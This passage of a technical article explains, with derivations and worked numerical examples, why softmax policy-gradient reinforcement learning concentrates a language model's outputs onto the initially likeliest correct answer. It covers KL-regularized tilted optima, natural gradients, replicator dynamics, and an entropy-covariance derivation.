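# Softmax policy gradients and the covariance account of entropy decline

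## Softmax policies, policy gradients and the tilted optimum

The covariance account of entropy decline explains why language models give less varied answers after reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, a program or a second model scores them, and each update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use it to make models follow instructions and to improve their reasoning in mathematics and code. During this training, the entropy of the outputs, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible outputs, usually falls fast. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes a practical symptom, in which a single sampled answer becomes more accurate but the chance that at least one of many samples is right can drop below what it was before reinforcement learning.

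The covariance account attributes the decline in entropy to an interaction between the softmax, which turns a model's raw scores into probabilities, and the policy gradient, the update rule behind most of this training. To judge the account, a reader needs definitions of both and a description of the distribution that training would reach if it solved its objective perfectly.

### From logits to a policy

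A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its context $h$ is the prompt plus whatever it has written so far. For each context the network computes one unnormalized score per token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the softmax converts them into probabilities, as Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, set out in the standard notation. With $z_a$ for the logit of token $a$,

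$$\pi(a\mid h)=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}.$$

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is $e\approx2.7$ times as likely, and one whose logit is 5 higher is about 148 times as likely. If all the logits are finite, no token has a probability of exactly zero or one.

In reinforcement learning a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each state. A language model fits this description in two ways, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes. On the token-level reading, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. On the response-level reading, the state is the prompt and the action is the whole response $y$, so there is a single decision and a single score (a "bandit" problem, in the jargon).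 The two readings describe the same model, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Much of the theory concerns tabular policies, which are simpler than neural networks because they have a separate parameter for every state and action. In a tabular softmax policy, each action has its own logit, and raising one doesn't change the others. A neural network computes all logits from shared weights, so an update for one context also changes the probabilities in others. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) studies the tabular case and points out a difficulty that arises even there. The best policy is deterministic, and a softmax policy can only approach it as its parameters go to infinity.

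### Reward, advantage and the policy gradient

Let $r(y)$ be the reward for a response $y$. In training on mathematics, it is often 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. We want to maximize the expected reward $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\,r(y)$, where $\theta$ are the model's parameters. With 0-or-1 rewards, $J(\theta)$ is the probability of a correct answer.

The expected reward is a sum over every possible response, far too many to enumerate. REINFORCE, the oldest policy-gradient method, gets around this with the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$:

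$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\,r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y).$$

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own samples, so a batch of responses is enough to estimate it. The update pushes each sampled response towards higher probability in proportion to its reward. The policy appears in both the gradient and the sampling, so a response that the model rarely writes rarely gets a push.

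With rewards of 0 and 1 this estimate is noisy. The remedy is to subtract a baseline, some number $b$ that does not depend on the response. The expected gradient stays the same, because $\mathbb{E}\,\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y)=\nabla 1=0$. The natural baseline is the policy's own average reward on the prompt, and the difference is the advantage:

$$A(y)=r(y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta}\,r(y').$$

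If the model solves a problem 40% of the time, a right answer has an advantage of 0.6 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.4. Once it solves the problem 90% of the time, these advantages become 0.1 and −0.9. The advantage changes with the policy, but its average under the policy is always zero.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, estimates the baseline by brute force. For each prompt the model writes a group of $G$ responses, and the scores of the group supply both the average and the scale. The whole method fits in one formula:

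$$J_{\text{GRPO}}=\mathbb{E}\,\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\Big),\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}.$$

Here $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the ratio between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that generated the sample. The clipping removes the incentive to move that ratio far from 1, and the KL term penalizes drift from the starting model. When training takes a single step per batch of samples, as in the original *DeepSeekMath* run, every ratio equals 1 and the reward part of the gradient is the REINFORCE gradient weighted by $A_i$, except that it is divided by response length. Every token in a response gets the same weight, even if it had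 no effect on the outcome.

If two of eight responses in a group are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right, their rewards are equal and the reward term contributes nothing. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all responses are right or nearly all are wrong, a bias that Lambert discusses.

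### Entropy, per token and per response

The entropy of a policy in a given context is the average of minus log-probability:

$$H(\pi)=-\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a).$$

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Four equally likely tokens have entropy $\log4\approx1.39$. The entropy is 0.94 if their probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and 0.17 if they are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. A policy that puts all its probability on one token has entropy zero.

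The entropy of whole responses is the sum of the next-token entropies at each prefix, weighted by how often the model reaches that prefix. Suppose the first token is a fair choice between two options (0.69 nats). After the first option the rest is fixed, and after the second there is one more fair choice. The response entropy is $0.69+\tfrac12\cdot0.69\approx1.04$ nats. Computing it directly from the three possible responses, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, gives the same figure.

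A model that averages 0.1 nats of entropy per token looks nearly deterministic at each step, but its distribution over 500-token responses has 50 nats of entropy. Much of that entropy may come from different wordings of the same solution. So neither low entropy per token nor high entropy per response shows how many solutions the model has left.

### The KL penalty and the tilted optimum

Maximizing reward alone gives a model no reason to keep anything else it has learned. The common safeguard is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. This divergence is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. The regularized objective is

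$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,r(y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

and for $\beta>0$ its maximum over all distributions has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac1Z\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Dymetman gives a proof that takes two lines. Substitute $r(y)=\beta\log Z+\beta\log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$ into the objective, and the reference policy cancels:

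$$J_\beta(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero exactly when $\pi=\pi^*$. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and describes the result as the base policy exponentially tilted by the reward, which is why $\pi^*$ is called the "tilted optimum".

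Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes $Z$. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, build their analysis on the ratio that remains:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

If two responses have equal reward, the last term vanishes. They keep the ratio they had in the reference policy, whatever the value of $\beta$. Consider a prompt with two right answers, A and B, and one wrong one:

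| Policy | A (right) | B (right) | Wrong | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Tilted optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| Tilted optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.00007 | 0.56 |
| Everything on A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A stays three times as likely as B in every tilted optimum, but the entropy changes. In this example it first rises a little, because the reference policy's most likely answer was wrong, and then falls as that answer disappears. Removing errors can lower entropy, so a fall in entropy does not prove that training has gone past its target. A change in the ratio between equally good responses is much better evidence that it has.

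The fixed ratio holds only for complete responses. The ratio between two competing next tokens can legitimately change under $\pi^*$ if one leads to right answers more often than the other, so falling token entropy is ambiguous in the same way.

Papers disagree about how much diversity the KL penalty protects. Since $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=H(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, the penalty contains an entropy bonus. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) notes that the regularized optimum gives every action a non-zero probability if the reference does, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. This is true of the optimum only in a very weak sense, because a non-zero probability can still be negligible. GX-Chen and colleagues consider two responses that are equally likely under the reference and differ in reward by 0.1. At $\beta=0.001$,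 the better one becomes more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other, which in practice will never be sampled.

Values that small are realistic. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04, and *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 0.001 in the main stage of its method. Dymetman calculates that with right-or-wrong rewards, a reference policy that is right 10% of the time needs only $\beta\approx0.23$ for its tilted optimum to be right 90% of the time. At 0.04, the tilt multiplies the probability of each right answer relative to each wrong one by $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion, so the tilted optimum is practically the reference policy with its wrong answers removed.

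### What changes at β = 0

Lambert observes that KL penalties have become less common with the move to reasoning training and that many setups turn them off entirely. For example, *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools in mathematics, omits the penalty from its GRPO objective.

With right-or-wrong rewards the objective then has no unique solution. As Dymetman stresses, every distribution over right answers achieves the maximum expected reward of 1. In the example above, a 75/25 split between A and B is optimal, and so is answering A every time, or B every time. More generally, any distribution over the highest-scoring responses will do. (If a single response has the highest reward, putting everything on it is the only optimum.)

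As long as $\beta$ is positive, there is one optimum. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, that optimum approaches the reference policy restricted to right answers, with the 75/25 split intact. At exactly zero, the objective does not determine the split, so the result of a run depends on its starting point, the update rule and sampling noise.

A small positive $\beta$ favors the 75/25 split only weakly. The identity in the proof shows that a policy $\pi$ falls short of the optimum by $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. A policy that always answers A has a divergence of $\log(1/0.75)\approx0.29$ from the split, so at $\beta=0.001$ it falls short by about 0.0003, where a right answer is worth 1.

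GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the tilted optimum is itself often concentrated, because the rewards differ slightly or because the reference policy already strongly favoured one right answer, so even a perfect optimizer would produce a narrow policy. This may explain part of the low diversity of trained models, but it cannot explain policies that are narrower than their own $\pi^*$, which do occur. Dymetman trained a toy model of three-token sequences with exact gradients and small $\beta$, and it finished with an entropy of about 0.04, compared with 2.0 for the reference restricted to right answers. That model could not represent the restricted reference, which might explain its collapse, but a larger model that could represent it collapsed as well.

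Other researchers blame reward maximization. Korbak, Perez and Buckley argued in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that the standard objective leads to distribution collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure to expected reward, with the KL term only opposing it. But when several answers tie for the highest reward, a policy that keeps them all has the same expected reward as one that keeps a single answer. Any pressure towards one answer must therefore act through the updates on the way to the maximum. This leaves open why trained policies end up more concentrated than $\pi^*$.

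## Derivation: why the expected update favours actions that are already likely

Suppose a policy gives the three possible answers to a prompt probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The first two are right and earn a reward of 1, and the third is wrong and earns 0. The average reward is 0.7, so the advantages are 0.3, 0.3 and −0.7. Answers 1 and 2 earn the same reward, but a step of gradient ascent on expected reward raises the logit of answer 1 six times as much. This happens because the gradient for each logit includes the answer's probability as a factor, which a short derivation shows for a tabular softmax policy.

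### What one sample does to the logits

Suppose the policy samples action $c$. Its log-probability is $\log\pi_c=z_c-\log\sum_b e^{z_b}$. The derivative of this with respect to $z_c$ is $1-\pi_c$, and with respect to any other logit $z_j$ it is $-\pi_j$. REINFORCE multiplies these derivatives by the advantage $A_c$ and the learning rate $\eta$:

$$\Delta z_c=\eta\,(1-\pi_c)\,A_c,\qquad \Delta z_j=-\eta\,\pi_j\,A_c\quad(j\neq c).$$

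Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, points out that these changes always sum to zero. If the sampled action did better than average, its logit rises and the others fall, each in proportion to its own probability. If it did worse, its logit falls and the others rise, again in proportion to their probabilities. For the three answers, in units of $\eta$:

| Sampled answer | How often | Advantage | Logit 1 | Logit 2 | Logit 3 |
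|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.12 | −0.03 | −0.09 |
| 2 (right) | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.18 | 0.27 | −0.09 |
| 3 (wrong) | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.42 | 0.07 | −0.49 |
| Average | | | 0.18 | 0.03 | −0.21 |

The rare right answer gets the bigger push when it does come up: 0.27 against 0.12. Li also has a formula for the length of the whole update vector,

$$\|\Delta z\|=\eta\,|A_c|\sqrt{1-2\pi_c+\textstyle\sum_b\pi_b^2},$$

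where $\sum_b\pi_b^2$ is the chance that two independent samples coincide. Sampling answer 2 moves the logits by $0.34\eta$ in total, and sampling answer 1 by only $0.15\eta$. The square root is largest, close to $\sqrt2$, when a nearly deterministic policy samples something other than its usual action, and it is close to zero when the policy samples the usual action. Li concludes that rarely chosen actions receive proportionally larger updates, which helps the policy learn from surprises. That is correct for a single sample, but training adds up many of them.

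### What the samples add up to

A rare action gets its large push only when the policy samples it. To find the average change in logit $a$, weight each case by its frequency:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Delta z_a=\eta\Big[\pi_a(1-\pi_a)A_a-\pi_a\sum_{c\neq a}\pi_cA_c\Big].$$

The advantages average to zero under the policy, so $\sum_{c\neq a}\pi_cA_c=-\pi_aA_a$. Substituting this leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Delta z_a=\eta\,\pi_a A_a.$$

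This gives the last row of the table: $0.6\times0.3=0.18$, $0.1\times0.3=0.03$ and $0.3\times(-0.7)=-0.21$.

The factor $1-\pi_c$ cannot make up for rare sampling. If an action has probability 0.001 instead of 0.1, the push per sample is about 11% larger, at 0.999 rather than 0.9 times the advantage, but the action is sampled a hundredth as often. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, describe this for a GRPO batch of $K$ sampled responses, where an answer of probability $\pi$ has an expected count of $K\pi$ and a chance of $1-(1-\pi)^K$ of appearing at all. With eight responses, an answer of probability 0.1 appears in 57% of batches, and an answer of probability 0.001 appears in fewer than 1%.

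Larger batches would make the updates less noisy, but the factor $\pi_a$ would remain. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) derives the same $\pi_aA_a$ without sampling, by differentiating the policy's expected reward when the value of every action is known. The factor there comes from the slope of the softmax. If an action has a probability of 0.001, changing its logit hardly changes the policy, so it hardly changes the expected reward.

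The probability factor also applies to wrong answers, so common mistakes lose logit faster than rare ones. A likelier answer can also gain more than a better one. Suppose a grader gave answer 1 a reward of 0.8 and left the other rewards unchanged. The average reward would be 0.58, and the updates to the three logits would be $0.132\eta$, $0.042\eta$ and $-0.174\eta$. Answer 1's logit would still rise faster than answer 2's, at least for a while, even though answer 2 has the higher reward.

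Rising logits do not guarantee rising probabilities, because what counts is how a logit moves relative to the rest. For a small step, the probability of action $a$ changes by

$$\Delta\pi_a=\eta\,\pi_a\Big(\pi_aA_a-\sum_b\pi_b^2A_b\Big).$$

In the example, the sum is 0.048, so the probabilities of the three answers change by $0.079\eta$, $-0.002\eta$ and $-0.077\eta$. Answer 2 is correct and has a positive advantage, but an exact gradient step still makes it slightly less likely.

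### The natural gradient and the tilted family

Ordinary gradient ascent treats a change of 0.1 in one logit as the same size of step as a change of 0.1 in any other. The natural policy gradient measures a step by how much it changes the policy, so it allows longer steps in the logits of rare actions. Formally, it multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which for a softmax is $F=\operatorname{diag}(\pi)-\pi\pi^\top$. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, observe that the ordinary gradient is exactly $F$ times the vector of rewards. The inverse therefore cancels $F$, and each logit moves by its reward, or equivalently by its advantage, since a constant added to all logits has no effect. (Strictly, $F$ has no inverse in the direction of that constant, which is why the constant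 is free.)

In the example the natural updates are $0.3\eta$, $0.3\eta$ and $-0.7\eta$. Equally good answers get equal increases. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, write both methods as one flow, the limit of very small steps:

$$\dot z_a=\pi_a^{\,q}A_a,$$

with $q=0$ for the natural gradient and $q=1$ for the ordinary one.

Under the natural gradient, probabilities change at the rate $\dot\pi_a=\pi_aA_a$, which evolutionary biologists and game theorists call the replicator equation. In the example these rates are 0.18, 0.03 and −0.21, the same numbers as the ordinary gradient's changes in the logits above. The probabilities of equally good answers grow by the same percentage when $\pi_aA_a$ is the change in the probability, but likelier answers grow by a larger percentage when it is the change in the logit.

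Because the rewards do not change during training, the natural flow has an explicit solution. After time $t$ each logit has gained $t\,r_a$, up to a common constant, so

$$\pi_t(a)\propto\pi_0(a)\,e^{t\,r(a)}.$$

This is the formula for the tilted optimum with $\beta=1/t$ and the initial policy as reference. Natural-gradient training with no KL penalty therefore passes through every tilted optimum in turn. At $t=2$ it reaches the optimum for $\beta=0.5$, and at $t=10$ the one for $\beta=0.1$. The formula also holds for large steps, since $k$ steps of size $\eta$ give exactly $t=k\eta$. Answers 1 and 2 have equal rewards, so their probabilities stay in the ratio 6:1 throughout, as they do in any tilted optimum with this reference.

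*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) bases a model of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers on this identity. Liu adds that GRPO stays close to the tilted family, with a total variation distance below $3\times10^{-4}$ in numerical tests. But Liu's bound on that distance depends only on how much GRPO's division by the standard deviation varies during training, so it seems to assume the natural gradient's geometry. GRPO uses the ordinary gradient on the model's parameters. In the three-answer example, that gradient leaves the family at its first step, and the distance from the family eventually exceeds 0.1.

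Other papers also use the replicator equation to describe ordinary policy-gradient training. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) calls the equation an idealization chosen because it is easy to solve, and notes that ordinary gradient ascent on the logits gives a different, cubic equation. The substitution may matter little for questions about expected reward, but it completely changes the result for how probability is split between equally good answers, because the replicator equation keeps that split fixed.

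### The path of the ordinary gradient

The ordinary gradient flow looks harder to solve, since each logit's speed depends on all the probabilities. Barzdukas and colleagues found a change of variables that makes it manageable. Let $u_a=e^{-z_a}$ and $S=\sum_b e^{z_b}$, so that $\pi_a=1/(u_aS)$. Then

$$\dot u_a=-u_a\dot z_a=-u_a\pi_aA_a=-\frac{A_a}{S}.$$

The probability of the action has dropped out. Two answers with equal reward have equal advantage, so their $u$'s fall at the same speed and the difference $e^{-z_2}-e^{-z_1}$ never changes. If the logits start at the log-probabilities, each $u$ starts at one over the probability: 1.67 for answer 1 and 10 for answer 2. The gap stays at 8.33. As $u_1$ shrinks towards zero, the ratio between the two answers,

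$$\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2}=\frac{u_2}{u_1}=1+\frac{8.33}{u_1},$$

grows without limit.

Li observes that the logit changes sum to zero, so the product $u_1u_2u_3$ stays at its initial value of $1/(0.6\times0.1\times0.3)\approx55.6$. This is a second constant, and the two constants together determine the whole path. At $u_1=0.2$, for example, $u_2=8.53$ and $u_3=55.6/(0.2\times8.53)\approx32.6$. Taking reciprocals and normalizing gives probabilities of 0.971, 0.023 and 0.006.

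Here is the path at four levels of expected reward, next to the tilted policy at each level. These figures are calculated from the two constants, assuming exact gradients and no KL penalty.

| Expected reward | Answer 1 : answer 2, ordinary gradient | Entropy (nats) | Answer 1 : answer 2, tilted policy | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (start) | 6 : 1 | 0.90 | 6 : 1 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 10.7 : 1 | 0.59 | 6 : 1 | 0.69 |
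| 99.4% | 43 : 1 | 0.15 | 6 : 1 | 0.44 |
| 99.9% | 103 : 1 | 0.06 | 6 : 1 | 0.42 |

Entropy falls in both columns as the wrong answer disappears. Under the tilted policy it levels off at 0.41 nats, the entropy of a 6:1 split, while under the ordinary gradient it continues to zero. At 99.4% reward, the policy trained with the ordinary gradient has about a third of the entropy of the equally accurate tilted policy.

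Most of the fall in answer 2's probability comes late. It falls from 0.10 to 0.077 as the reward rises from 70% to 90%, then to 0.023 as the reward reaches 99.4%. Stopping a little short of perfect accuracy would preserve much more of the original split, at least in this example.

Does the likelier answer always end up with everything? Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, under exact gradient flow, every answer below the best reward loses all its probability and that the ratio between two equally good best answers keeps growing unless they start level. They leave open whether the ratio grows to infinity or settles at some finite value. The zero-sum property closes the gap for this flow. The logits of the inferior answers go to minus infinity, so for the total to stay constant at least one logit among the best answers must go to plus infinity, and the likeliest of them is always the highest.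 Its $u$ therefore falls to zero, while the $u$ of every less likely best answer stops at a positive number, the initial gap. The likeliest best answer ends with probability one. (Best answers that start exactly tied for the lead share it, but as Lochab and colleagues note, sampling noise breaks such ties.)

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, state the same outcome for an averaged model of GRPO, in which the correct answer with the highest initial probability comes to dominate the other correct answers. Convergence theory alone would not have shown this. When several actions are best, the argument in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) uses their summed probability, which goes to one however it is divided among them.

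### How fast the gap widens

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse* is the source of the most sweeping version of this argument, and its theorem matches the derivation above. For any two outcomes $i$ and $j$,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j}=\pi_iA_i-\pi_jA_j.$$

The abstract of *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* instead describes a log-ratio that grows linearly with the reward difference. That is how the log-ratio behaves under the natural gradient, which would leave the ratio between equally good outcomes unchanged. In its discussion of the theorem, the paper also interprets the equation as a feedback loop in which the ratio grows exponentially. This assumes that the leading outcome's update signal keeps growing with its probability. For right-or-wrong rewards, the signal eventually shrinks, because the advantage of a right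 answer vanishes as the policy improves.

In the three-answer example, the ratio between answers 1 and 2 eventually grows roughly as $4.6\sqrt t$. The ordinary flow reaches 90% reward at $t\approx5.4$, 99.4% at $t\approx90$ and 99.9% at $t\approx510$. (The natural flow reaches the same levels at 1.3, 4.3 and 6.1.) The collapse is therefore inevitable but slow towards the end, so a real run may well stop long before it is complete.

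Lochab and colleagues give a similar formula for GRPO, in which the log-ratio between the probabilities of two right answers grows at a rate proportional to $A^+(\pi_1-\pi_2)$, where $A^+$ is the advantage that all right answers share. They describe this rate as increasing while the gap widens, which holds only if $A^+$ stays constant. In large groups, GRPO's standardization makes $A^+$ equal to $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, where $p$ is the probability of a right answer. In the example, $A^+$ falls from 0.65 at the start to 0.08 at 99.4% reward, and the product $A^+(\pi_1-\pi_2)$ falls from 0.33 to 0.07.

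With right-or-wrong rewards, standardization only multiplies the ordinary expected update by a positive number, because all right answers to a prompt have the same expected standardized advantage and all wrong answers share another. In a tabular policy with small steps, GRPO would therefore collapse at a different speed but pass through exactly the ratios and entropies in the table above.

Noise in the grader has the same effect in Rad and colleagues' model. If a grader rejects a fraction $\delta_{\text{FN}}$ of right answers and accepts a fraction $\delta_{\text{FP}}$ of wrong ones, the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to $J=1-\delta_{\text{FN}}-\delta_{\text{FP}}$. As long as $J$ is positive, the policy still moves towards the same answer, but more slowly. At $J=0$ it doesn't change, and when $J$ is negative it moves towards wrong answers. This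 assumes that the grader's error rate is the same for every right answer, and likewise for every wrong one. A grader that rejected answer 2 more often than answer 1 would give answer 1 a higher average reward in addition to its higher starting probability.

### Taking the factor out

Hennes and colleagues wanted to remove the extra $\pi_a$ to help agents adapt to opponents who change their strategy, rather than for diversity. A softmax policy gradient adapts badly to such opponents, which they illustrate with matching pennies, where the policy-gradient player wins if both coins show the same side. The opponent shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the switch, the player has almost stopped playing tails, so the logit for tails rises very slowly even though tails now wins every round. Adding a third action that always forfeits makes the player do much worse,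 and its shortfall against the best fixed choice grows in proportion to the length of the game.

Their remedy, neural replicator dynamics (NeuRD), changes one line of the algorithm. The ordinary update, summed over all actions, and the NeuRD update are

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\sum_aA_a\nabla_\theta\pi_a\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Delta\theta=\eta\sum_aA_a\nabla_\theta z_a.$$

NeuRD does not differentiate through the softmax, so its update lacks the factor $\pi_a$. For a tabular policy with a single state, each logit then changes by its action's advantage, as it does under the natural gradient. Hennes and colleagues also show that in this case NeuRD is the same algorithm as Hedge, which makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its accumulated reward. In a neural network, NeuRD applies the natural gradient only at the softmax and the ordinary gradient everywhere else, which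 avoids inverting a Fisher matrix for the whole network. On two small poker games and the card game Goofspiel, NeuRD converged faster than the ordinary policy gradient and came closer to equilibrium play.

Language-model training has not simply adopted this fix. One obstacle is that NeuRD needs an advantage for every action, whereas a language model gets a score only for the responses it samples. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) compares the sampled versions of both methods. To estimate a sum over all actions from one sample, an algorithm must divide by the probability of the action it sampled. In the ordinary policy gradient, this division cancels against the factor $\pi_a$ in $\nabla\pi_a=\pi_a\nabla\log\pi_a$, but in NeuRD nothing cancels it. When NeuRD samples an answer of probability 0.001, it multiplies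 that answer's update by 1,000, and the other 999 times out of 1,000 the answer gets no update of its own. The resulting estimate is correct on average but has very high variance.

Morrill and colleagues tried a compromise that divides by $\min(1,\pi+\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a constant between 0 and 1. At $\epsilon=0$ this is NeuRD, and at $\epsilon=1$ the division disappears. The best results on two simple control tasks came at roughly $\epsilon=1$. That setting did nearly as well as the ordinary policy gradient at catching a falling ball, but at balancing a pole the method did substantially worse than the ordinary gradient whatever the value of $\epsilon$. The factor that makes updates to rare actions small also keeps the ordinary gradient estimate steady.

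*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse* also proposes dividing by the answer's probability, but applies the division only to the reward and leaves the rest of the policy gradient unchanged. The expected update becomes $\eta\big(r_a-\pi_a\sum_br_b\big)$, which in the example is $-0.2\eta$, $0.8\eta$ and $-0.6\eta$. The logit of answer 1 now falls although the answer is right, and the policy settles at half answer 1 and half answer 2, whereas the natural gradient would have kept them at 6:1. The division also changes the goal, because the policy converges to probabilities proportional to reward. An answer worth half as much as the best one keeps half as much probability. The policy still reaches the maximum expected reward when rewards are right-or-wrong, but never does when they are graded.

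### From a table of logits to a language model

A language model has no logit for a whole answer, only for the next token in a context. If each context had its own separate logits, the expected update for token $a$ after the text $h$ would be

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Delta z_{h,a}=\eta\,P(h)\,\pi(a\mid h)\,A(h,a),$$

where $P(h)$ is the probability that the model writes $h$ in the first place and $A(h,a)$ is how much better its responses do on average if $a$ comes next. Rarity now counts twice. A line of reasoning that the model begins one time in ten gets a tenth of the updates at its opening token, for a given advantage, and also a tenth at every later choice along the way. The model therefore improves more slowly at carrying out its unusual approaches, which in turn makes their opening tokens look worse than they could be.

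When tokens and contexts share weights, the change in the logits is the logit gradient multiplied by the matrix $(\partial z/\partial\theta)(\partial z/\partial\theta)^\top$, so an update to one logit also affects other tokens and contexts. Li presents the logit updates as independent of the architecture, but this is true only of the gradient with respect to the logits. If the matrix is close to a multiple of the identity, the tabular results carry over. Otherwise, two answers that share most of their wording may rise together, whatever their probabilities.

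The optimizer can also matter. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its size. For a tabular policy with exact gradients, this would largely cancel the factor $\pi_a$, because each logit would have its own scale. In a network, each parameter affects many tokens, so the cancellation may not happen. The derivation establishes a bias in the gradient, but how much of it remains in a large model has to be measured.

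Sharing across prompts also matters for the drop in many-sample accuracy that often accompanies reinforcement learning. In the three-answer example, the policy loses answer 2, but its chance of being right rises throughout training, and so does the chance that at least one of several samples is right. Liu proves that the same holds under exact gradient flow for any set of prompts that each have their own tabular policy. Accuracy can fall on some prompts only if they share something with prompts that improve. In Liu's model, prompts share solution strategies. If a strategy does poorly on average, training lowers its probability, and accuracy falls on the problems that only it can solve.

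Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately produced an extreme case of this. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, with about equal probability. "Alice" answered correctly when the prompt carried the label A and refused when it carried the label B, and "Bob" did the reverse. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on label A alone. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% with label A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions with label B. Alice earned more reward than Bob during that training, so a natural gradient would have selected her too. The experiment confirms that a shared choice can improve results on one set of prompts while harming them on another, but it does not test which of two equally good options the ordinary gradient favours.

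## Derivation: entropy change as a covariance

In the three-answer example, raising the logit of answer 1, which is already the most likely, concentrates the policy, while raising the logit of answer 2 spreads it out. To first order, the change in entropy is minus the covariance, under the policy, between the answers' log-probabilities and the changes in their logits.

### The entropy gradient

Take a single context with entropy $H$. When logit $a$ rises, the probabilities change at the rates $\partial\pi_b/\partial z_a=\pi_b(\mathbf 1[a=b]-\pi_a)$, so

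$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_a}=-\sum_b(\log\pi_b+1)\frac{\partial\pi_b}{\partial z_a}=-\pi_a\big(\log\pi_a-\mathbb{E}\log\pi\big).$$

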